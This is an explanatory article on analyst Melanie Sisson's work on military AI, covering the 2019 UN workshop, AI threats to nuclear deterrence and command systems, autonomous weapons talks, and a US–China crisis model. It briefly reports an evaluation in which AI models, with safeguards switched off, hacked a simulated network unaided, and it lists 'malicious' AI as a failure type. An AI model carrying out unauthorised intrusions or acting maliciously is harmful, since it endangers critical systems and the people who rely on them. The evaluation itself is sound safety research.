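# Melanie Sisson on military AI, nuclear deterrence and US–China rules

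## Melanie Sisson's career and the UN workshop on military AI

Melanie W. Sisson is a US defence analyst and a senior fellow at the Brookings Institution, a policy research institute in Washington. She studies how governments use armed force and the threat of it. As part of that work, she examines how artificial intelligence (AI) affects military decisions, whether it could make nuclear deterrence less reliable, and which limits on AI the United States and China might both accept.

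Her views carry some weight because of the people she works with. She consults for the US Department of Defense, according to Brookings' profile *Melanie W. Sisson*. In February 2022 she briefed a lieutenant general at US Strategic Command, which is responsible for American nuclear forces, on how new technologies affect deterrence. A year later she testified on China before the House Armed Services Committee. She has also worked in diplomacy, first with the UN's disarmament office and later in connection with a Track II dialogue between Brookings and Tsinghua University in Beijing. Track II dialogues are unofficial talks between experts and former officials of two countries that bind neither government.

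According to her CV on the Brookings website, Sisson started her career at the FBI, where she was a Presidential Management Fellow from 2003 to 2005. She then spent nine years at the RAND Corporation, a research organisation that does much of its work for the US military, and earned a doctorate in political science from the University of Colorado in 2013. After three years at a mental health organisation in Denver, she returned to defence in 2018 as director of the Defense Strategy and Planning programme at the Stimson Center, a Washington think tank. In 2020 she became vice president of analysis at Govini, a young company that applies AI to defence data, and in 2021 she moved to Brookings. Her book *The United States, China, and the Competition for Control* came out in 2025.

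Several terms recur in her work. Deterrence means keeping an adversary from acting by convincing it that acting would leave it worse off than holding back, so it depends on what the adversary sees and believes. Crisis stability is high when neither side in a confrontation feels pressure to strike first or escalate. Two states can deter each other for years and still have poor crisis stability if each thinks that whoever moves first will win. A confidence-building measure is a step, such as notification, information exchange or a hotline, that lowers the risk of misreading the other side.

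NC3, or nuclear command, control and communications, refers to the systems that warn of attack, carry orders and control nuclear forces. ISR, or intelligence, surveillance and reconnaissance, covers finding, watching and tracking military targets. A lethal autonomous weapon is one that can select and attack targets without further human action, although governments have argued for years over exactly what counts as one.

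In 2026, armed forces use AI to sift surveillance data, advise commanders and guide drones. In NPR's *Killer robots* (2026), Imogen Foulkes described semi-autonomous drones, still controlled remotely by people, killing civilians in Ukraine, Sudan and Gaza. The Associated Press reported in ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) that, according to activists, armed drones able to strike independently have already flown in a few conflict zones, though not widely.

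### The workshop of August 2019

*The Militarization of Artificial Intelligence*, the earliest title on AI in Sisson's list of publications, collects papers from a workshop of the same name. The UN Office for Disarmament Affairs convened the workshop at UN headquarters in New York with two US policy organisations, Sisson's Stimson Center and the Stanley Center for Peace and Security. The Swiss government paid for it.

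The UN Office for Disarmament Affairs' *The Militarization of Artificial Intelligence* (2019) has the date of the workshop, August 2019, on its cover, but the Office's catalogue entry for the collection (2020) gives the publication date as 3 June 2020. The workshop took place more than three years before ChatGPT appeared, so the participants knew AI as image classifiers, game-playing programs and self-driving cars.

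Experts from UN member states, industry, universities and research institutes met for two days. The organisers had commissioned three discussion papers, each from a different country's perspective. Paul Scharre of the Center for a New American Security wrote the American paper, Vadim Kozyulin the Russian one and Wu Jinhuai the Chinese one. Jennifer Spindel, a political scientist at the University of New Hampshire, compared them in an introduction.

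Sisson wrote the summary of the discussion as a rapporteur. It also appeared separately as the Stimson Center's *Multistakeholder Perspectives on the Potential Benefits, Risks, and Governance Options*. She attributes opinions to unnamed "participants" and does not say where she stood, so quoting the summary as her position would be a mistake. She records how far the participants agreed, from beliefs that all of them expressed to questions that they debated and left open.

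### The risks

Participants distinguished machines that help people decide from machines that act on their own, a difference the term "AI" tends to obscure. Most of the dangers they described do not require autonomous weapons and arise while a person is still formally in charge.

The first danger is opacity. Armed forces are likely to use AI to give commanders information and, in some settings, to make the whole decision. These settings include places where communications have failed and cyberspace, where events move faster than people can think. Using AI this way could improve commanders' control over their forces, but it could also weaken it. Suppose a system combines radar tracks, satellite images and intercepted messages into one assessment of what an enemy is doing. If nobody on the staff can trace how the system reached that assessment, nobody can tell whether it is sound. A fault may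 be accidental, or an adversary may have caused it by hacking the system or tampering with the data from which it learns.

Linking several AI-enabled systems makes a fault harder to find, because an error in one becomes an input to the next. Sisson says military AI will probably move toward such linking. Workshop participants debated whether an attacker could use AI to corrupt command and control, including early warning of nuclear attack, but did not settle the question. They did think designers could reduce the problem by prioritizing transparency. Sisson also wrote about threats to nuclear forces in a 2021 paper.

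Scharre (2019), in *Military Applications of Artificial Intelligence*, explains why testing may not catch hidden errors before a war. The self-driving car company Waymo had by then driven more than 10 million miles on public roads and was simulating another 10 million every day. Armed forces had little or no comparable data on war, because wars are rare and no exercise fully recreates one. A system could do well in every trial and then fail in slightly different conditions. Scharre linked this to the narrow AI of 2019, whose performance could collapse outside the task it had learned. That description no longer fits the general-purpose models of 2026, and the fighting in Ukraine has since produced a great deal of battlefield data. But none of that data comes from a war between the United States and China, where a failure would matter most.

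The participants feared that people would trust systems they cannot check. The more complex a system is, the more tempting it is to rely on it without understanding it, and the less likely anyone is to notice when it goes wrong. As examples, Scharre cites two friendly-fire incidents in 2003 involving the highly automated US Patriot air-defence system, which human operators did not prevent even though they were part of the decision. He also cites a psychological experiment in which people followed a robot the wrong way through a smoke-filled building during a simulated fire, even after the experimenters had told them that the robot was broken.

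He also describes a case in which an officer did not defer to an automated system. In 1983 a Soviet early warning system reported five incoming American missiles because its satellites had picked up sunlight reflected from clouds. Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov correctly judged that the system was malfunctioning. Scharre worries that an officer using a more complex and opaque system might defer to it. These cases are decent evidence that people over-trust automation, though not always. They are weaker evidence about how much AI adds to the problem, since the military systems involved were older forms of automation.

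Misplaced trust in AI is more dangerous when leaders are in a hurry. Wanting to decide faster than a rival, or just fearing that the rival will decide faster, is enough to push them into acting on whatever the AI produces. Under that pressure they become prone to automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine's output too much, and they may reject information that contradicts the output or merely surprises them. Waiting for a second source starts to look reckless. Once fighting has begun, events could move too fast for anyone to understand and respond to them, and people would lose some control over how destructive the conflict becomes. Crisis stability could suffer even before the fighting starts, because a leader who believes that delay is fatal has a reason to escalate first.

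Scharre compares this with automated share trading. In the "flash crash" of May 2010, brittle algorithms and high-frequency trading helped to take nearly 10 per cent off the US stock market in minutes. Two years later a runaway algorithm cost the trading firm Knight Capital $460 million within 45 minutes. If anything, the comparison understates the danger in war, because a stock exchange can suspend trading. In her introduction to the UN Office for Disarmament Affairs collection, Spindel notes that all three discussion-paper authors observed that war has no referee to call a time-out. She concludes that militaries will have to build in their own circuit breakers and give up some of the speed they wanted.

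A machine can also do exactly what its owners asked and still cause an escalation they do not want. During the Cuban Missile Crisis of 1962, US leaders decided to attack if the Soviets shot down an American reconnaissance plane over Cuba. When the Soviets shot one down, the leaders changed their minds. People are poor at predicting what they will prefer in situations they have not experienced, which psychologists call projection bias. If the leaders had handed the decision to an autonomous system in advance, it would have carried out the attack. Better engineering does not reduce this risk, because the system would have been working as intended.

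Competition between states works against the remedies. Participants worried somewhat about lone actors with AI tools, but doubted that such people could use them on a large scale. They worried more about arms races between states. Past arms races led governments to spend heavily and badly. Arms races also tend to escalate, since each side sees the other's new capability as a threat and responds to it. AI adds a further difficulty because governments and companies were still discovering what it was good for. A state that fears falling behind has an incentive to field a system before testing it properly, and to conceal its work. Its rival, seeing less, has more reason to assume the worst and to hurry as well. Systems fielded this way are the most likely to contain the errors that opacity hides.

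Scharre did not quite agree that this was an arms race. He thought that because commercial companies were driving most of the innovation in 2019, the situation did not resemble the old contests in battleships or nuclear weapons, in which countries spent escalating sums without gaining a clear advantage. He preferred to call it a security dilemma, in which each state acts to make itself safer and all of them end up less safe. The disagreement matters more for how much governments will spend than for accidents, because Scharre too expected competition to erode safety and to push people out of decisions for the sake of speed.

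Each step in this reasoning is plausible, but Sisson reports the steps as possibilities. She does not estimate how likely any of them is or cite a case in which they all occurred together. A two-day conversation among invited experts could hardly have produced such evidence, and the participants cautioned against alarmism.

### Benefits and governance

Participants thought that governments had paid too little attention to what military AI could do well. It can take over work that is "dull, dirty, and dangerous", keep people out of harm's way, and make logistics and sensing cheaper. Their firmest claim was that AI had already improved intelligence, surveillance and reconnaissance (ISR) by giving decision makers more information, and more accurate information, including from places that people cannot reach. Commanders can use it to schedule maintenance and reduce harm to civilians. Participants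 also hoped, more speculatively, that AI might help peacekeeping by making the capacities and motivations of military actors clearer to others.

Some of the properties that worried participants could, in the right conditions, steady a crisis. Scharre points out that accurate early warning of a surprise attack would be stabilising, because a state that knows it cannot achieve surprise has less reason to try. But surprise attacks are so rare that there is hardly any data from which to learn their signs. In the 1980s a Soviet intelligence programme, Operation RYaN, looked for signs of an American nuclear strike in indicators such as the level of blood bank supplies. An AI trained on such poor indicators would give flawed warnings, and its opacity could make the flaws harder to see.

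According to Spindel, Wu argued more boldly that increasing automation would promote stability, because states could predict the outcome of a war more reliably and would fight only if they expected to win. But these predictions would give a state a reason to attack if each side's system predicted that side would win, or if one side correctly foresaw an easy win.

When participants discussed governance, they kept running into uncertainty. Nobody knew how armed forces would use AI, whether existing international law covered the problems that might follow, or which forum should deal with them. The technology was changing quickly, and even a basic concept like autonomy had no standard definition. Some participants doubted that current law could govern every military application. They thought that international humanitarian law, which governs conduct in war, might not suit certain uses or might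 have unintended effects when applied to them.

They did agree in general that no single instrument would be enough. The approaches they had in mind were self-regulation by industry, transparency and confidence-building measures, and agreements between governments. The practical proposals were modest:

- shared terms for use in industry, government and diplomacy
- common test protocols and good programming practice
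- openness by governments about new AI-based capabilities
- private-sector members on the committees that review new weapons
- training in international relations for engineers, and in AI for officials and officers

Most of these proposals would not need a treaty, and a government could adopt several of them alone. Openness about new capabilities is the hardest because, as the participants had already said, competitors benefit from hiding them. Sisson does not record a ranking of the proposals or a plan for getting rivals to accept them. At the end, the participants agreed that the UN was a useful place to keep talking.

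### Lethal autonomous weapons

Sisson writes in the summary that lethal autonomous weapons get public attention because people can easily imagine them and because they raise serious legal and ethical questions. Everyone at the workshop believed that other kinds of military AI were still not well understood.

Sisson's Brookings curriculum vitae and the workshop summary don't directly state whether she supports or opposes a ban. The publications listed in the curriculum vitae, which runs to about the start of 2025, include no title on a ban or a treaty, and the summary makes no recommendation about either.

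Governments have spent more than a decade on the question, mostly in Geneva under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty with 128 member states that restricts particular kinds of arms. In September 2026 they agreed on a text defining lethal autonomous weapons, as Agence France-Presse reported in Geo News' *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026). The text was a first step towards possible treaty talks and created no binding rules.

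Brazil, Austria, Belgium, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed that the convention's review conference in November launch negotiations. Around 100 countries wanted legally binding rules soon, while the United States, Russia and Israel opposed them, according to the Reuters report in The Jerusalem Post, *States agree to UN talks aiming to regulate 'killer robots' by 2028*. The United States instead suggested five years of discussion on optional guidelines. Because the convention works by consensus, a single state can block any decision. The conference ended on 21 November with states promising to work out a possible accord by 2028, but without deciding whether it would be binding. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC, 2026) regretted the lack of a clear and immediate mandate to negotiate a binding instrument.

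The arguments for binding rules are partly about ethics and partly about responsibility. Georgia Hinds, a legal adviser at the ICRC, told NPR that leaving life-and-death decisions to an algorithm crosses a moral line, however good the technology becomes. She added that a machine, unlike a commander, cannot be held responsible for violating the law. There is also a practical reason to act quickly: Anna Hehir of the Future of Life Institute, a campaigning research organisation, expects the weapons to spread because, unlike nuclear weapons, some are easy to buy or build. But the leading military powers want fewer limits on developing them, and no government wants to come second in a race for new weapons.

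Support for regulation looks much broader where no state has a veto. In *163 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons*, the campaign Stop Killer Robots reports a vote in the UN General Assembly, whose resolutions on such matters are not binding. Outside the UN, a series of summits on responsible military AI has tried a voluntary approach that covers military AI in general, which is closer to the range of subjects at the 2019 workshop. The 2026 summit, in A Coruña, Spain, produced a declaration that neither the United States nor China joined.

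## How AI could weaken nuclear deterrence: the 2021 paper

In *Anticipating the Effects of Emerging Technologies on Nuclear Deterrence* (2021), Sisson gave her own view of the threat to nuclear forces. Participants at the UN workshop, whose views she had recorded two years earlier, had left that danger unresolved. She wrote the paper for Strategic Multilayer Assessment, a US Defense Department programme that invites papers from outside experts, as part of a project on how strategic deterrence might fail.

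Sisson considered three technologies. She judged that hypersonic missiles add no new threat to American retaliation. AI-enabled cyber operations against nuclear command systems (NC3) are a near-term threat. AI combined with sensors and uncrewed vehicles is a medium-term threat, because it could find forces that depend on staying hidden.

### Second-strike capability

A state has second-strike capability if it can absorb a nuclear attack and still respond with nuclear weapons. Sisson thinks nuclear deterrence works only while each side believes the other has this capability. If one of two rivals lacked it, the other could destroy its whole arsenal in a surprise attack without facing retaliation. In a crisis, the stronger side would then have a reason to strike, and the weaker side would have a reason to fire before it lost its weapons. When both sides can retaliate, neither gains by striking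 first. Because deterrence depends on what each side believes, even a technology that does not work can undermine it if leaders believe the technology works.

In a footnote, Sisson counts a second strike as sufficient if a state can land any nuclear weapon on the other's territory. This is a much lower standard than the US government's in the 1960s, which required retaliation to destroy 20 to 25 per cent of the enemy's population and 50 to 75 per cent of its industrial capacity. Sisson cites those figures in a later chapter for Williams, Younis and MacKenzie's *Project Atom 2024*, a collection from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS) in Washington. Second-strike capability is harder to lose under her standard, because an attacker would have to destroy practically all of a state's nuclear forces.

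Governments have defended their nuclear forces by hardening missile silos, spreading weapons out and keeping them ready for rapid launch, and have hidden them by moving them around on land or putting them in submarines. Sisson asks whether new technologies could defeat either kind of protection. In 2021 many military uses of these technologies were still plans, and she thought they put new pressure on the foundations of nuclear stability without overturning them.

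### Hypersonic missiles

Hypersonic missiles fly lower than ballistic missiles and can manoeuvre like cruise missiles, but at higher speeds. Americans who worried about them thought the missiles could avoid detection, get past missile defences and arrive with little warning, even from far away. Sisson notes that analysts had not agreed that they could do these things.

Even if they can, she argues, the American ability to retaliate is no less secure. The easiest targets are missiles in silos, and strategists had known for decades that those were vulnerable. A faster missile does not help an attacker who does not know where a submarine is. The United States also has more warheads, spread more widely, than its adversaries will have hypersonic missiles for the foreseeable future. By the same reasoning, she thinks the United States does not need hypersonic weapons to secure its own ability to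 retaliate. Russia says it wants the missiles to overcome missile defences, but she points out that cheaper and better-proven countermeasures already exist. She suspects that status is a large part of the appeal.

This argument is convincing about whether American forces would survive an attack, but less reassuring about how much time a president would have to think. A president has a reason to launch silo-based missiles on warning, before incoming weapons can destroy them, and a shorter flight time leaves fewer minutes to find out whether the warning is false. Relying on submarines and aircraft, as Sisson prefers, would ease that problem, because a president who is confident that they will survive can wait.

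### Cyberattacks on nuclear command

A hidden submarine is useless if the order to fire never reaches it. Nuclear command, control and communications (NC3) systems gather, process and pass on information, and like other computer systems they can be attacked. Sisson writes that an intruder might disable a state's ability to launch or change where its weapons are aimed. Intrusions could also cause accidents and unintended launches. She expected AI to make cyber operations more sophisticated and effective. Cyber tools are cheap, so they appeal especially to states that are otherwise at a disadvantage, and she names Iran and North Korea.

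Her most important point is that deterrence would dissolve if a government merely believed it had disabled its adversary's NC3. The attacker has no safe way to check, so it could start a war in the mistaken belief that its sabotage had worked, and then suffer the retaliation it thought it had prevented. A government that discovers an intruder in its own system may be unable to tell whether the intruder is spying or preparing an attack, and during a crisis it has reason to assume an attack.

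Sisson acknowledged that public sources did not show whether anyone had targeted an NC3 system or how good the defences were. She reasoned instead from what states had done to other networks, such as Russia's attacks on critical infrastructure and China's long record of cyber espionage.

AI systems have since become much better at hacking. In December 2026, the UK AI Security Institute reported in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* that two OpenAI models with their safeguards switched off broke into its hardest simulated network without human help in every completed run. The result supports Sisson's general forecast about AI and hacking, but it is only indirect evidence about nuclear command, because nobody was defending the network and NC3 systems are presumably much harder to break into.

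AI can also help defenders. In *Exploring the Implications of Military Artificial Intelligence for Deterrence* (2025), Erica Lonergan, who teaches international affairs at Columbia University, notes that AI can speed up the discovery and repair of weaknesses as well as their exploitation. Lonergan does not predict which side will gain more. For NC3, that may depend on how quickly governments can repair old and secret systems, and outsiders cannot judge how quickly they can do so.

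### Finding hidden forces

The third technology is a combination of several. Sensors are getting more precise, AI can search the large amounts of data they produce, and uncrewed vehicles can carry the sensors for long periods through the air, through space and under water. Commercial demand drives much of this progress. Together these tools improve intelligence, surveillance and reconnaissance, and Sisson expects them to make nuclear forces easier to find, track and target. A state could even find its rival's nuclear forces by accident while watching for something else.

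A small improvement in tracking can greatly reduce the retaliation an attacker faces. Suppose, in a hypothetical case, that a state has 200 warheads and its enemy can find and destroy 90 per cent of them in a first strike, leaving 20. If better tracking lets the enemy destroy 99 per cent, only two survive, so destroying a tenth more warheads cuts the retaliation by nine-tenths.

| Warheads before the attack (invented figures) | Survivors if 90% are destroyed | Survivors if 99% are destroyed |
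|---|---|---|
| 200 | 20 | 2 |
| 2,000 | 200 | 20 |

Two warheads would still meet Sisson's low standard for a second strike, if they reached their targets. But two is only the average number that would survive. If each of the 200 warheads has a 10 per cent chance of surviving, independently of the others, the chance of losing them all is 0.9 to the power of 200, or less than one in a billion. If each has a 1 per cent chance, the chance of losing them all rises to 0.99 to the power of 200, or about 13 per cent. A sensible leader would not start a nuclear war for a 13 per cent chance of escaping retaliation, but a desperate one might. In reality the chances are not independent, because one submarine carries many warheads and a single breakthrough in tracking could expose a whole fleet.

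The table also shows why small nuclear powers have more to fear. A state with 2,000 warheads keeps 20 even if its enemy destroys 99 per cent of them. A state with 200 would need to build 1,800 more to be equally safe. It can also spread its weapons over more places, or put more of them to sea, so that the enemy finds a smaller share. Sisson expects states with small arsenals to take such precautions, and by 2021 China was expanding its arsenal and building up its submarine force. A state can do either without intending to attack, but a rival counting its warheads may think otherwise. Sisson thought that Russia and the United States did not yet need more missile submarines, but that the pressure to build them would grow as tracking improved.

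Submarines are the hardest targets for an attacker. Sisson thinks the ocean will remain a good hiding place longer than anywhere else, but she expects it to become easier to search eventually. Herbert Lin, a Stanford researcher who works on security and technology, likewise writes in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons* (2025) that AI and advanced sensors could make submarines much less survivable and a disarming first strike more likely. Neither shows that anyone can carry out such a strike now. An attacker would have to locate nearly every submarine at about the same time and destroy them all before any could fire, which is much harder than finding one.

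The side hiding its weapons can use AI too. Lonergan cites Edward Geist's argument that AI may work as a "fog of war machine", making military deception more effective and so preserving nuclear deterrence. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that the 200 warheads are on 200 launchers, hidden among 1,800 identical-looking decoys. If an enemy can see all 2,000 objects but has only 400 missiles, and every missile hits, it will destroy about 40 real launchers and leave 160. Better AI might learn to tell the decoys apart. The defender would then need better decoys, and nobody knows who would win that contest.

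Lonergan doubts that AI has any single effect on deterrence. She compares it to electricity, which enables many things and is not itself a weapon. Greater speed and autonomy can make a threat of punishment more credible, but they can also make it harder to assure an adversary that it will be spared if it backs down. More accurate information about an adversary's intentions can prevent wars that begin with a misunderstanding. When she complains about "hype", she is criticizing bigger claims than Sisson's, such as the argument by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang that a rival's progress towards superintelligent AI could create an opportunity for a disarming strike.

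Trinkunas and Lin (2026) are more alarmed than either. They think that emerging technologies may achieve effects that once required nuclear weapons, giving states a reason to strike first, and that the old assumptions about rationality and deterrence no longer hold. Sisson's position in 2021 was more cautious and easier to defend. She identified two uses of AI that bear directly on retaliation and explained how each could weaken it. But she goes too far in calling the movement towards better tracking of nuclear assets "inevitable". The spread of sensors may well be inevitable, but whether they find the weapons depends partly on how well the other side hides them.

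### AI inside early warning systems

Sisson's 2021 paper is mostly about what an adversary might do to American forces. A government could also create a problem for itself by putting AI into its own nuclear command, control and communications (NC3). Participants in the UN workshop raised this possibility when they discussed early warning.

Lin says nobody has seriously proposed letting a computer decide to launch nuclear weapons. The proposals that need thought fall between that and trivial uses such as auto-complete in a word processor. AI might predict when missile parts will fail, help plan a cruise missile's route, combine data from several sensors or suggest options to commanders. The public does not know how any particular country uses AI in nuclear command.

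Lin's example is a false alarm in November 1979, when a training tape somehow got into an operational US warning computer. A realistic training tape contains the same data that the sensors would produce in a real attack. Lin thinks an AI system that combined all the sensor data would almost certainly have concluded that the attack was real. Someone had to look beyond the data to recognise the mistake. The AI system in this example is hypothetical, and one with access to other information, such as what the other side's leaders were doing that day, might do better. But more accurate sensors would not have helped, because the false data came from the tape.

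Keeping a person in charge does not solve this by itself. Lin imagines a fully automated chain that begins with satellites and radars and ends with a confident recommendation to a national leader. The leader makes the final decision but has only the information the machine provides. Promises of human control, including the one Joe Biden and Xi Jinping made in 2024, leave it unclear whether a person must also assess the warning. Lin prefers phrases such as "meaningful human control" because they at least make people ask what the human is supposed to do.

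A false warning is also more dangerous when the country receiving it relies on vulnerable silos, because that country may feel it has to launch before the attack arrives. AI could reduce the danger by resolving conflicting signals faster, or increase it by producing false ones. Lin suggests using AI first where people have time to check the output, where they can compare it with a known right answer, and where the rest of the system can keep working if the AI fails. Maintenance meets those conditions fairly well, but judging an enemy's intentions during a crisis does not.

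### The remedies

Sisson recommends four things:

- modernising the air- and sea-based parts of the US nuclear force
- making NC3 more resilient, with backups for when defences fail
- agreeing with other states on limits to how they use ISR
- agreeing to ban physical attacks and cyberattacks on NC3, both on the ground and in space

The United States can do the first two alone. Neither is a permanent solution, since she expects the oceans to become easier to search and says cyber defences will never be impenetrable. But they don't depend on trusting anyone, and they would be useful even if her forecasts about AI turned out wrong. She thinks investing in land-based missiles does little to counter the new technologies.

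The limits on ISR are the weakest of the four. Sisson calls for mutual controls on how states use ISR, or on how they target weapons, but doesn't say what the controls would be. Lin thinks that governments could not verify any agreement to limit military AI. They could use satellites to count silos and watch submarines being built, but not to see what a computer is doing. Visiting inspectors could be fooled, because it is fairly easy to disguise what code is for. Some rules about behaviour might be easier to check. A country might notice an uncrewed vehicle following one of its missile submarines, but it would have no way of knowing whether another country was using AI to search satellite pictures for its mobile missiles.

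Sisson's later work shows how hard it would be to draw the line. In *A deterrence response monitoring capability for the US Department of Defense* (2023), she and Dan Patt proposed using commercial sensing and machine learning to learn how Chinese forces react to American actions. The system would combine ships' transponder signals, radio emissions and satellite images to establish what Chinese naval and maritime militia vessels normally do. The United States would then take an action, such as holding a joint coast guard exercise with the Philippines, and measure the response. The method resembles how Facebook works out which advertisements lead to purchases. They estimated that the first such experiment would cost $50 million to $90 million a year.

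They wanted to prevent an accidental war, and better information could well help. But they also wrote that the available technology could monitor every domain, including under the sea. Chinese officers would have no good way to confirm that a system for watching militia boats was not also being used to study how missile submarines operate.

It is hard to see why governments would accept limits, since the country ahead in tracking would give up the most. Sisson herself wants the United States to keep investing in its own ISR. Her call for limits is compatible with her claim that the spread of ISR is inevitable, because states can own a technology and restrict how they use it. But they could easily break such a promise at short notice, because they would still have the technology.

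Sisson also gave Washington advice that did not require an agreement. *War is interested in you* (2021), published two months before the nuclear paper, warned that superior technology does not guarantee deterrence. Purchases that each look harmless could together create mistrust, so she wanted planners to test their strategies for ways they might cause a war. *Succeeding in the AI Competition with China* (Brandt, Kreps and colleagues, 2022), a brief she wrote with four others, had a more competitive purpose. It urged the Defense Department to leave most technology development to industry and concentrate on adopting the results quickly. It also recommended proper testing of AI-enabled weapons and more frequent expert talks with China about high-risk uses of AI. Those talks would be a reasonable place to find out whether the two countries could even define a limit on surveillance.

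A ban on attacking NC3 has better prospects, because every nuclear state relies on its own NC3 and would suffer if other states thought they could disable it. Satellites are one obstacle to such a ban. Lin describes a future war in which an AI system has authority to attack satellites that guide conventional weapons. If those satellites also serve nuclear forces, their owner may mistake the attack for the start of a nuclear one. Leaving these satellites out of the ban would miss much of the danger, but including them would put some very useful military targets off limits. Sisson returned to cyberattacks in a 2026 proposal.

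A government could also observe this rule without waiting for others to sign it. Sisson gives a reason to do so in her chapter for Williams and colleagues, who asked five experts how the United States should respond if Russia and China both used nuclear weapons in regional wars in 2027. She advised against attacking either country's nuclear infrastructure, even with conventional or cyber weapons. Short-range and long-range nuclear weapons may be kept at the same site, so a limited strike could look like an attempt to destroy the enemy's second-strike capability, and the enemy might respond by launching its remaining nuclear weapons. Two of the other experts recommended conventional strikes on the forces that had fired the nuclear weapons.

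## A model of how AI could start a US–China military crisis

In 2021 Sisson proposed limits on two military activities, tracking nuclear forces and attacking nuclear command systems. She did not compare them with the many other ways armed forces might use AI. In 2025, writing for a group of American and Chinese experts who had been meeting since 2019, she asked how the United States and China could decide which uses to deal with first.

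### The Brookings–Tsinghua dialogue

Brookings and Tsinghua University's Center for International Security and Strategy (CISS) began their track II dialogue on AI and national security in October 2019. They had held nine rounds by February 2024, according to CISS's *The China-U.S. Track II Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence and International Security* (2024), and 14 by June 2026, according to *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S.* (Xiao, Sun and colleagues, 2026).

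Chris Meserole said at the Brookings webinar *How Will Artificial Intelligence Impact Security Relations* (2025) that he helped to start the dialogue because he and his colleagues feared the two countries would build up military AI in response to each other while hardly talking about it. In the early rounds, each side wrote memos on how it thought AI could fail. Meserole considers these some of the group's most useful work, because a country that thinks its rival has overlooked the dangers has an incentive to cut corners on safety as well.

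The participants also worked through invented crises. Jacquelyn Schneider of the Hoover Institution, who wrote many of the scenarios, made sure nobody could tell whether the AI that had gone wrong was Chinese or American. That made it easier to discuss an accident as something neither side wanted.

The American and Chinese experts kept running into differences over words, so each side wrote its own glossary. The Americans published Brookings' *Glossary of artificial intelligence terms* on 30 August 2024 and have added to it twice. According to Brookings' *Laying the groundwork for US-China AI dialogue*, the two teams compared definitions published by their own governments' agencies rather than looking for the lowest common denominator. This is slower than agreeing on a vague phrase, but it can expose a disagreement that the phrase would hide. Under the American entry for "meaningful human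 control", for example, operators must make informed, conscious decisions and know enough to judge whether an attack is lawful. A government with a looser definition could promise human control even if it only required an officer to press a button.

Sisson is a member of the American delegation led by Colin Kahl, a former US undersecretary of defense for policy. The glossary credits the American experts as a group, so her contribution is unclear, but one entry is very close to her later work. That entry defines an "out of control AI-powered military crisis" partly as one in which governments cannot tell which of their own actions will escalate it, or whether the other side is escalating on purpose.

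### How a crisis unfolds

Sisson sets out her own model in *Steps toward AI governance in the military domain*, which also contains replies from Kahl and two Chinese members of the dialogue. The article had come out by 18 November 2025, when CISS posted Xiao Qian's reply (2025).

Sisson defines an AI-powered military crisis as a confrontation between states that begins when an AI-enabled military system fails or is used. She wants the US and Chinese governments to protect civilians from such crises through governance and preparedness. Governance, which can be anything from a joint statement to a binding agreement, makes a crisis less likely. Preparedness limits the harm if one happens anyway. She does not list preparedness measures, but one example would be backup power for hospitals, which would limit the harm from a cyberattack on the electricity grid without making the attack less likely.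 Most of the article is about governance.

The model divides a crisis into four phases:

- **Initiation:** an AI-enabled system fails, or a government uses one in a provocative or dangerous way.
- **Action:** the system does something that other states can observe.
- **Effect:** the action harms people, infrastructure, military forces or the environment.
- **Response:** the harmed state limits the damage at home, engages the military it holds responsible, or retaliates.

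Sisson names three kinds of technical failure. In the first, engineers can identify an error in the AI model. In the second, they cannot identify the error, either because the model is a "black box" whose workings nobody can follow or because the AI is malicious. In the third, something in the natural world, including space, distorts the signals the system receives.

She also names four kinds of government use, based on two distinctions. A government may disrupt another system, for instance by corrupting its data or flooding it with traffic, or destroy it by physical or cyber means. It may do either intentionally, or by accident or without proper authority. The examples in this table are invented.

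| | Intentional | Accidental or unauthorised |
|---|---|---|
| Disruption | A navy uses AI to jam a rival's drones | An AI cyber tool spreads into a network its operators never meant to enter |
| Destruction | A government orders an AI-guided strike on a radar station | An officer launches armed drones without permission |

The categories can overlap. If a drone fires when nobody wanted it to, that could be a technical failure or an accidental use, and Sisson does not say how to tell which. The distinction matters in practice because better testing might prevent technical failures, while stricter command procedures might prevent accidental use.

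An invented incident between two unnamed countries, as in Schneider's scenarios, shows how the phases connect. An AI system steers Country A's uncrewed patrol boat. A solar storm distorts the boat's satellite navigation signals, and the software fails to notice (initiation). The boat leaves its patrol area and speeds into waters where fishermen from Country B are working (action). It hits a fishing boat and kills four people (effect). Country B sends rescuers. Its commanders, who have seen a rival's naval vessel ram a civilian boat, also use an AI-run system to jam all of Country A's other uncrewed boats nearby (response).

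The jamming is an intentional disruption, so the response to one crisis initiates another. If Country A doesn't yet know what its own boat did, its commanders may think Country B has attacked their fleet for no reason. Sisson's model shows clearly why this can happen. The other side sees the action but not its initiation, and the same action could follow from a solar storm, a software error or an order. Xiao similarly warned in 2026 that governments may find it harder to distinguish a malfunction from a deliberate attack as AI systems become more autonomous and opaque.

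The model also shows that rules could apply at more than one point. Country A could have agreed to make its boats stop whenever their navigation signals looked wrong, and Country B to call before jamming anything. Either rule might have prevented the second crisis, but only the rule about stopping the boats could have saved the fishermen.

### What to govern first

The United States and China could not negotiate about every military use of AI at once. Sisson argues that they first need a method they both accept for setting priorities, and she proposes three.

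The most familiar way to rank AI systems is by risk, which Sisson defines as the probability of an event multiplied by the seriousness of its effects. A second way is to count the foreseeable scenarios in which each kind of system could start a crisis. The governments could also rank systems by maturity, or how soon each will be ready for military use.

These methods can give very different answers. The table applies them to three kinds of system, using invented numbers. Seriousness is the number of civilian deaths in a typical crisis, so risk is the expected number of civilian deaths per year.

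| System | Chance of starting a crisis in a year | Deaths if it does | Risk | Foreseeable scenarios | Years until ready |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uncrewed patrol boats | 10% | 50 | 5 | 12 | 0 |
| Swarms of armed drones | 2% | 2,000 | 40 | 30 | 2 |
| AI in nuclear early warning | 0.01% | 10 million | 1,000 | 5 | 5 |

Early warning comes first by risk, drone swarms by number of scenarios and patrol boats by maturity.

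Risk seems the most sensible of the three methods because it alone accounts for both how likely a crisis is and how bad it would be. But Sisson points out that there is no widely accepted way to estimate the probability of an AI-powered military crisis, or even of a broad category of them. In the example, nobody has the data to tell whether the chance of a crisis from early warning is one in ten thousand a year or one in ten million, yet the lower figure would cut the risk from 1,000 to 1 and move early warning from first place to last.

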